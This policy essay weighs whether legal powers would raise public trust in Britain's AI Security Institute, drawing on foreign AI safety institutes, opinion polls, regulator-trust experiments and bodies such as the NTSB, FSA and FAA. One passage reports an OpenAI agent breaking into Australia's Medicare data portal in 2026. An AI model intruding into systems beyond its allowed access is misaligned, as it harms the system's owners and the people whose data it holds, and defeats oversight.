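South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, gave the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Under the act, its purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI, and to maintain the basis for trust in a society that uses AI. Its tasks include analysing risks, developing methods of evaluation and working with institutes abroad.

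The act says that the science minister "may" operate the institute, so it does not clearly oblige the minister to keep it open. It also does not make the institute independent of the minister.

The act gives the powers over companies to the minister. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks and submit the results. The minister can demand information, send officials to inspect a company and order it to stop breaking the law. The institute can give technical advice on these decisions without having to make them. Britain could divide the work between AISI and a minister in the same way.

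The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a large AI company. The government also promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. Koreans who read that the institute has a basis in law could easily imagine much stronger enforcement. Any confidence they gained that way would depend partly on a misunderstanding, which a serious incident could expose.

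### Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, within a government technology agency. The institute publishes voluntary guides to evaluating AI models and testing them with simulated attacks. Parliament passed an AI law in 2025, mainly to promote research and use. It lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it contains no fines. In December 2025 the government planned to expand the institute towards the size of AISI. The expansion would give the institute more expertise, but developers could still refuse a test.

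Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million of public money. It has helped institutes from several countries test models together in different languages. A university base could make researchers seem more independent than civil servants, although the government chose the centre and pays for it. Measured trust in the government on AI is high in Singapore, even though the institute has no legal powers over developers.

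Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It belongs to the federal industry department, and an outside research organisation runs part of its programme. As in Britain, ministers could set up the institute without a vote in parliament. The government had also proposed a law on high-risk AI that might have made companies act on the institute's advice, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

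In November 2025, Australia announced an AI Safety Institute within its industry department, to open in early 2026. The following month, the government's national AI plan dropped an earlier proposal for compulsory safeguards and relied instead on existing laws and regulators. The institute could test models and advise those regulators, but it had no power to make a foreign developer report an accident.

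In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As the title suggests, the government was by then considering tougher rules.

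A duty to report might have shortened that delay. The European rules require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents promptly, but it might be unclear whether they covered an agent still being tested. Before the breach, only 30% of Australians thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate, according to *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. A new survey could show whether the breach increased doubts about these protections, and whether people blamed OpenAI, the government or the institute.

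### Trust in countries to regulate AI

For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, the median share who trusted their own country was 55%. India had the highest figure, 89%, and Greece the lowest, 22%. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

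The median share of people who trusted the EU was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU had the most ambitious AI law of the three, the AI Act, but Pew carried out the survey in early 2025, more than a year before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on advanced models. The EU's lead is therefore weak evidence that legal powers increase trust. People may have liked that the EU had passed a law, remembered its record on privacy, or simply preferred the EU to the United States or China.

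Greeks had the least faith in their own country's ability to regulate AI, even though the EU's AI Act applies there just as it does in the rest of the EU. This counts against the view that the act itself created the trust. American opinion also counts against it. Pew found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats, although both groups live under the same federal laws. A likely reason for this 18-point gap is that a Republican was president. The gap is slightly larger than the 16-point gap between the EU and the United States in Pew's international medians.

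In an older survey, respondents' confidence depended on which body the pollster named. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49% had this much confidence in the military. For managing AI in the public interest, 41% had confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government.

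The military is part of the federal government, so Americans were evidently willing to trust one public body with AI while doubting the state as a whole, though the two questions were about different tasks. They could view a testing institute in the same way. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of advanced AI and no government had an AI safety institute. Technology companies' lead over the government may also have depended on the vague label "tech companies", because people had less confidence in particular companies.

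### Why rankings cannot isolate legal powers

Whether public trust appears to track the strength of a country's laws depends heavily on the choice of poll. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, using data from the polling company Ipsos, puts trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly at 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States. Pew's figure for the United States was 44%. Ipsos asked about the government, while Pew asked about the country, which many people view more favorably than its government.

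General trust in government would distort the comparison even if every poll used the same question. Singaporeans express high trust in their government on many subjects, so their confidence about AI probably has little to do with how the country tests models. In Greece, a long debt crisis damaged people's faith in public institutions. A researcher who attributed Singapore's score to its AI policy, or Greece's to the AI Act, would be mistaking older attitudes toward government for a response to AI regulation.

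Public concern about AI also varies by country. In Pew's survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Differences in news coverage and in hopes for the economy may explain some of this gap. A worried public could demand strict laws and still doubt that they would work, while an optimistic public might trust its government because it saw little need for the government to act.

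Translation also makes it harder to compare survey results between countries. In English, "trust" can refer to somebody's honesty or competence, but the closest word in another language may lean towards one of these. "Regulate" can suggest protection in one country and red tape in another. People also use answer scales differently. Japanese respondents, for example, tend to choose moderate answers more often than Americans do, so a low share choosing "a lot of trust" in Japan may partly reflect this tendency.

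The interview method can also affect the results. Pew interviewed people by telephone in some countries and in person in others, and people may be more polite about their government face to face. Ipsos mostly uses online panels, and it warns that its samples in several countries, including Singapore, are more urban, educated or wealthy than the population. Differences between countries in a ranking may therefore partly reflect differences in the kinds of people sampled.

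Public trust may also affect which laws are passed. A government that people already trust may find it easier to pass a strong law, while distrust of companies or officials may lead voters elsewhere to demand one. Strong laws would then appear alongside high trust in the first case and low trust in the second, even if the laws had no effect on trust. With only eight institutes, and just one that has had strong powers for at least four months, no statistical adjustment could reliably separate these explanations.

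Following the same places over time would be more informative. Pew could repeat its question in 2027 and compare the change in trust in EU countries with the change in Britain. If trust rose by six points in the EU countries and by four in Britain, where AISI still had no powers, the European powers could account for at most about two points of the EU increase. This makes the large assumption that trust would otherwise have changed equally in both places, when an AI disaster or an election could affect one and not the other.

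The survey would also have to ask Europeans whether they had heard of the AI Office and what they thought it could do. If trust rose only among people who knew about its powers, that would strengthen the case that the powers mattered. An equal rise among people who had never heard of the office would probably have another cause, unless the powers had made AI products noticeably safer for everyone.

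## Whether powers create trust

Experiments and the histories of older safety bodies are a better test of whether legal powers cause trust than comparisons between countries. Stone reads AISI's poor rating as a demand for "what it was promised to become", a body that can investigate, audit and enforce. He gives this reasoning in a few lines, but a complete version of the argument needs four premises:

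1. People prefer a body with legal powers over AI companies to a body without them.
2. They rate AISI below independent regulators because it lacks those powers.
3. Giving AISI the powers would therefore raise public trust in it.
4. AISI would deserve that extra trust.

Stone argues for the first three. The fourth comes from O'Neill's point that trust is worth having only where the other party deserves it.

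### The evidence each premise needs

Researchers would have to show people two bodies that differed only in their powers and ask which they preferred to establish the first premise. Pollsters have mostly asked about policies instead. Large majorities favour these policies. For example, CIR Magazine reports that 89% of British adults support an AI regulator with enforcement powers, so most people evidently want somebody to hold such powers.

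The public's support for monitoring AI is clearer than its view of who should do it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in spring 2025. Asked to rate out of ten how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% chose six or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, but some respondents may have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved their trust.

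The closest experiment on AI is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including Britain, to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI, shown in pairs. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. Combining these features at random let them measure how much each one affected people's choices. Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Giving authority to governments raised it by only about three points, although British respondents were among those who preferred government authority.

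The three-point difference is small beside Diffusion's result, in which 78% favoured government powers and 10% favoured trusting companies. Part of the reason is that Diffusion's respondents had one thing to decide, while respondents in the experiment had to weigh three at once. They seem to have cared most about safety, and may have thought that who was in charge mattered less once the rules put safety first. The experiment doesn't test the first premise directly, because it didn't compare a public body that had powers with one that did not. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that trust in government had no bearing on whether people wanted AI regulated, which fits the British pattern of wanting powers without trusting whoever would hold them.

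The second premise is about people's reasons, which no pollster seems to have asked about. AISI's net favourability of −8 is 34 points below the regulators' +26, but unfamiliarity and the wording of the two labels could explain much of that gap. Testing the third premise would take a split-sample experiment on an institute's powers, or good measurements of trust before and after a real body gained them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on an AI safety institute, but several on other regulators give some idea of how large an effect to expect.

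### Fines and warnings in six countries

Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024), in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested whether people trust a regulator more when it is tough. In the summer of 2021 they surveyed 5,765 adults in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. Everyone read three short stories, about a vegetable grower that had sold produce with too much pesticide on it, a bank that had failed to spot money laundering, and a careless hospital whose patient records had been stolen by hackers.

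Most versions of each story then described what the regulator did. The researchers randomly varied whether it applied the rules strictly or flexibly, whether it imposed a high fine or gave a formal warning, and whether it let the organisation explain itself first. A control group read only about the regulator's general role. People then rated the regulator's competence, concern for the public interest and honesty on seven-point scales. These three qualities correspond to ability, benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust.

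On average, people who read about enforcement of any kind trusted the regulator no more than the control group did. The researchers had expected tougher enforcement to increase trust, and it did so slightly among those who read about enforcement. The table shows how many points each change added to trust.

| Change in the story | Food safety | Finance | Data protection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
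| High fine instead of a warning | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Strict instead of flexible rules | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Organisation allowed to explain itself | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

These effects are small on a seven-point scale. If the first two add together, a regulator that was both strict and punitive would gain 0.27 points. The difference in average trust between countries was about three times as large, with the Netherlands 0.88 points higher than Israel. Fines had their weakest effect in data protection, probably the closest of the three fields to AI, and that effect was too small to rule out chance.

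Fining an organisation instead of warning it raised trust by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation of AISI's favourability scores in Diffusion's survey was about 67 points, so an effect of this size might raise its score by roughly seven points, from −8 to about −1. That would close a fifth of the gap with independent regulators. This estimate is rough because it treats favourability as equivalent to trust and applies the result to Britain, which was not in the experiment. The true effect could easily be half or double seven points.

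One good answer from supporters of powers is that toughness seemed to help most in Israel, where trust in regulators was lowest. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that a regulator people already trust has little more trust to gain. Four in five British adults doubt the government's ability to control AI, so an AI regulator in Britain might have as much to gain as an Israeli one. But the British like their existing regulators fairly well, and a new one might start with some of that goodwill.

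Every regulator in the experiment had powers. Even the lenient ones warned that a fine could follow if the organisation didn't fix the problem soon. The experiment therefore compared regulators that punished with regulators that held back, and AISI is neither because it has no power to punish. People might not care whether the police fine speeding drivers or caution them, and still think much less of a police force that could do neither. The results count against the idea that an AI regulator must be harsh to win trust, but they provide little evidence about whether it needs the power to act.

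Each respondent also read only a few sentences about each regulator. In real life, people may hear of a dozen fines over ten years and slowly conclude that a regulator is serious. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues accept that single actions could build a reputation this way. They also suggest that a regulator's independence, accountability and transparency may matter more to trust than its style of enforcement, though they did not vary those three qualities.

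### Telling people what a regulator decided

An earlier Dutch experiment did vary transparency. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues divided 1,546 adults among three real agencies overseeing financial markets, schools and health care. A control group read a general description of the agency. Everyone else also read that the agency had given an organisation that broke the rules a second chance, and had then imposed a sanction. Some of them also read how the agency had reached its decision, why, or both.

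People who learned about the decisions trusted the education and health care inspectorates more than the control group did. For the financial regulator, the difference was too small to be sure of. Across all three agencies, what people had read accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. Giving reasons raised trust more than other kinds of information only for the education inspectorate. That case was the hardest to judge, because the fine came out of a school's budget and could have hurt its pupils.

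The extra trust is usually attributed to openness, but it could have come from punishment, because everybody who learned about the decisions also learned that the agency had eventually punished somebody. Respondents did approve of the sanction more than the second chance, except where a school was paying. The later six-country experiment makes punishment a less likely explanation, since reading about enforcement did not raise trust overall. If openness was responsible, AISI could get some of the benefit without a new law.

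Some figures from the same survey cast some doubt on the second premise. Before the experiment, the researchers asked people what they knew about each agency and whether they trusted it to do its job well.

| Agency | Had heard of it | Had a reasonable idea of what it does | Trusted it to do its job well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 96% | 59% | 70% |
| Health care | 94% | 54% | 69% |
| Financial markets | 66% | 28% | 63% |

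At least 35% of people (63 minus 28) therefore trusted the financial regulator without a reasonable idea of what it did. The question asked people to agree with a favourable statement, which probably raised the figure a little. Even so, many of them must have trusted an official name, or Dutch regulators in general. If people can trust a regulator without knowing its powers, some British adults may distrust AISI without knowing that it has none.

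Changing how a regulator is set up also seems to have limited effects on trust. In *Do Regulators' Democratic Qualities increase Willingness to Trust Companies?*, Maman (2022) told 1,984 people about an invented app that needed full access to their financial data, and varied four democratic qualities of the regulator that oversaw it. Only inclusiveness directly raised trust in the company. A regulator with all four qualities also raised trust in the company, but indirectly, by increasing people's trust in the regulator.

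### Trusting the product instead of the regulator

Maman's experiment measured trust in a company, which governments may care about more than a testing institute's popularity, because ministers want people to use AI. Statutory powers could encourage that use even if nobody learned who held them.

*Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms* (Maman, Feldman and Levi-Faur, 2023) offers some support for this. In two experiments with 1,195 people, the researchers described a financial technology firm under different kinds of regulation. People trusted the firm less when the state relied on alternatives to traditional regulation, such as letting firms regulate themselves. But where people trusted the regulator highly, trust in the firm rose even when the regulator relied on the firm's pledges.

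Both sides of the British argument can cite these results. AI companies' agreements with AISI are pledges of a sort, so the main result suggests that they reassure people less than a law would. The exception suggests that the agreements could work well if people trusted AISI first, but only 19% of British adults currently view it favourably.

The effect of official approval can be larger. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* describes an experiment in which people considered a medical device that used AI. Learning that a regulator had approved the device multiplied the odds that they would intend to use it by 1.73. If half of a group would have intended to use it anyway, approval would raise that share to about 63%. Approval also cut the odds of having doubts by 39%. Yet it did not make people more likely to say they would trust the device's results,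 whereas good performance and expert endorsement did.

The difference may come only from how the questions were worded, since intending to use a device is a way of relying on it. People may also have taken approval to mean that the device was safe enough to try, but not that it was accurate. In either case, they were responding to a regulator's power to decide whether doctors can use a medical device, and AISI has no such power.

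Chatbots are very different from medical devices, however, and results of this kind do not transfer well. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reviewed research on whether the EU's law could make people trust AI more, and concluded that the findings did not generalise. For example, people trusted AI less in emotional matters such as support for parents. Large experiments on regulators' disclosures have had similarly qualified results. *Regulators as guardians of trust* reports an experiment with 5,303 people and describes the effect on trust in the regulated industry as modest and dependent on circumstances.

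### An investigator that cannot give orders

Experiments measure people's immediate reactions to a few sentences of text. The evidence about older safety bodies is messier, but it covers decades in which they could gain or lose trust.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can only recommend changes, mostly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other regulators, which may refuse. It can't ground aircraft or fine airlines. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The law also stops people who sue over an accident from using the board's reports as evidence, so an airline can help investigators without the resulting report being used against it in those lawsuits.

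The NTSB is in some ways a model for AISI, but it doesn't depend on goodwill. It can take charge of wreckage and subpoena documents and witnesses. In March 2024 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of the workers who dealt with doors at one of its factories, two months after a door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing supplied the names that day. Public embarrassment was probably the main reason, but Boeing also knew that the board could have compelled it. AISI had no such power when it couldn't get Claude Mythos 5.1.

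Journalists and politicians treat the NTSB's findings on the cause of an accident as nearly definitive. The wider public's trust in the agency is hard to judge because no regular poll seems to measure it. Most people probably encounter the NTSB only for a few days after a crash, when an investigator briefs the press on what is known so far, and AISI rarely has a similar occasion to address the public.

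### Taking food safety away from the farming ministry

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. The official inquiry later concluded that the public felt betrayed and that government statements about risk had lost credibility. Many people blamed the dual role of the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which was supposed to both promote farming and protect consumers.

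The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000 as a department without a minister. An act of Parliament gave it the job of protecting consumers and the right to publish its advice, and its board met in public. In the agency's own surveys, confidence in it rose over its first few years. By the early 2020s, about nine in ten people had heard of the FSA, and around three-quarters of those who knew something about it trusted it to do its job.

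These figures are favourable, but they don't show that powers produced the trust. The surveys began when the agency did, so there is no comparable figure for the ministry before it. Fear of BSE was also fading because confirmed cases in British cattle had fallen from more than 37,000 in 1992 to about 1,400 in 2000 and just over 200 in 2005. Any agency in charge of food in those years would have looked more reliable over time.

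Even if the reform deserves the credit, it changed officials' powers less than anything else. Throughout the BSE crisis, officials could already inspect food businesses and seize unsafe food under earlier laws. The FSA added distance from the farming industry and a habit of working in the open, so its history is better evidence that independence creates trust than that enforcement powers do.

### Statistics without political interference

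The UK Statistics Authority is the closest case to a before-and-after test of legal independence. Parliament created it in 2008, partly because people suspected ministers of manipulating official figures. It oversees the Office for National Statistics and answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. It can't fine politicians who misuse statistics, but it can object in public. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, about his claim that leaving the EU would give Britain control of £350 million a week. Norgrove called the claim "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson disputed the criticism and remained foreign secretary.

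In a 2005 government survey, only 17% of people believed that official figures were free of political interference. In NatCen's more recent surveys for the authority, roughly seven in ten of those who gave a view believed this of ONS statistics. Comparing the two figures overstates any improvement since the 2008 reform, because the older one is a share of everybody surveyed, while the newer one leaves out those who couldn't say. If a third of people had no view, seven in ten of the rest would be 47% of the whole sample.

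An increase from 17% to 47% would still be very large. But the later surveys also asked about the ONS by name, and people may think better of statisticians than of "official figures", which they mostly hear from politicians. Some of the rise is probably real, but nobody can say how much came from the change in the law.

The authority's recent history also shows that public trust can stay high when trustworthiness falls. In October 2023 the ONS suspended some figures from its main survey of employment because too few people were answering it, and economists and the Bank of England complained for long afterwards that they couldn't rely on the data. Most of the public never noticed the problem, and in NatCen's 2023 survey well over eight in ten of those with a view still said they trusted the ONS. Legal independence had protected the statisticians from ministers, but it couldn't fix the survey's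 low response rate.

### A strong regulator that failed

The FAA can do almost everything that supporters of an AI regulator ask for. No airliner can carry passengers in America until the agency has certified it. The FAA can demand evidence, inspect factories, fine companies and ground whole fleets. For decades, regulators in other countries largely accepted its judgement when approving American aircraft.

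Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and Europe soon followed. The FAA said there was no basis for grounding it, then grounded it a day later. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the agency's oversight had been badly inadequate. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, which gave them a conflict of interest.

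No pollster seems to have asked Americans the same question about the FAA before and after the crashes, so the damage to its public standing is hard to measure. Its standing among experts clearly suffered. European regulators insisted on their own review and test flights, and approved the plane's return two months after the FAA cleared it in November 2020.

*What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* describes an experiment with 752 politicians, officials, lobbyists and businesspeople in six countries. As one would expect of professionals, their trust in an agency depended on how well it performed. It made no difference whether the agency was national or European. The FAA's legal powers were the same before and after the crashes, but its performance had changed people's minds.

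The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers because it didn't have enough of its own who understood the aircraft. An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on AI companies in the same way, because they know their models best and pay staff far more than the government does. AISI has avoided this so far by running its own tests. If a law required it to approve every frontier model by a deadline, it might have to start accepting the companies' results.

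### What makes people believe a safety body

Powers can help a body win trust when people see it use them. In the experiments, this effect was small and depended on who was punished, but it is the only one of these effects that AISI couldn't have at all without a new law. A power that officials use in private, as those at the European AI Office can, would do little for public trust.

A body needs very little power to criticise others in public. The NTSB criticises the FAA, and the Statistics Authority criticises ministers. Outsiders find such criticism convincing because the body makes a powerful enemy each time. AISI has begun to do this with its findings on GPT-6 Astra, and a statutory right to see models would make this less risky.

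The FSA and the FAA both show how much depends on separating regulators from the people they judge. Britain moved food safety out of a ministry that promoted farming. The FAA allowed a manufacturer to assess its own work, and the FAA's powers made that closeness more dangerous because airlines and passengers took its certificate as proof of an independent check. A power to approve models would make AISI's place beside the government's AI Taskforce much harder to defend.

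Powers also affect how the public would judge AISI after a disaster. If an AI model caused serious harm tomorrow, AISI could fairly say that it had no power to stop the release. If it had the power to halt models, it would have to explain why it hadn't done so. People would be right to hold it responsible, but it might lose more trust through one bad decision than it had gained through years of quiet enforcement.

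How an institute responded to a failure would matter too. In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) showed 1,568 Danish adults news of a regulator's failure, followed by different responses from the regulator. Silence tended to do worst. The most effective responses justified what the regulator had done or set out a plan to put things right. Admitting responsibility did not seem to be what made a response effective. The results varied by regulator and kind of failure.

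Statutory powers let a regulator make stronger commitments. It can promise to inspect every similar product next month, while a body that works by consent can promise only to ask companies for more access. If people had wrongly assumed that AISI could block a model, they might also hear its truthful explanation that it couldn't as an excuse.

### Whether the extra trust would be deserved

Stone says that a body meant to build public confidence should "look and feel like an independent watchdog with statutory teeth", and warns against offering the public a "government-adjacent institute" that relies on voluntary cooperation. This is good advice if ministers take all of it, but it would be easier to give the body the appearance of a watchdog without the statutory powers. If ministers only renamed AISI the Independent AI Regulator, its ratings might well go up, but only because more people would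 be mistaken about what it could do.

Somebody who cares about whether trust is deserved can therefore support statutory powers without any polling. If AISI finds a danger and the company releases the model anyway, AISI has been competent and honest, but nobody is safer. On this view, people want a safety body to protect them, and a body that can't act on its findings doesn't deserve to be trusted to do that. The small effects in the experiments don't affect this argument, because its reason for giving AISI powers is that they would make it more useful.

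The NTSB has a high reputation even though it can't ground a plane, but it can manage without that power because the FAA can ground a fleet based on the NTSB's evidence. Nobody in Britain has an equivalent power over frontier models. The British state as a whole therefore lacks this power, and could give it to a body other than AISI.

Defenders of voluntary AISIs can reply that people believe investigators because investigators do not punish. The people involved speak more frankly to them, and they have no earlier decision to protect. If the FAA had been the only body investigating the 737 MAX, it would have been judging its own decision to certify the plane. An AISI that had approved a model would likewise have an interest in clearing the model if something went wrong.

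This argument strongly supports separating investigators from those who punish, but only weakly supports relying on consent. The NTSB does not punish anyone, yet it can demand access to the wreckage. Its witnesses know that the law limits what others can do with its reports, and that they cannot refuse to cooperate. AISI does not punish anyone either, but it cannot compel the companies it tests to cooperate.
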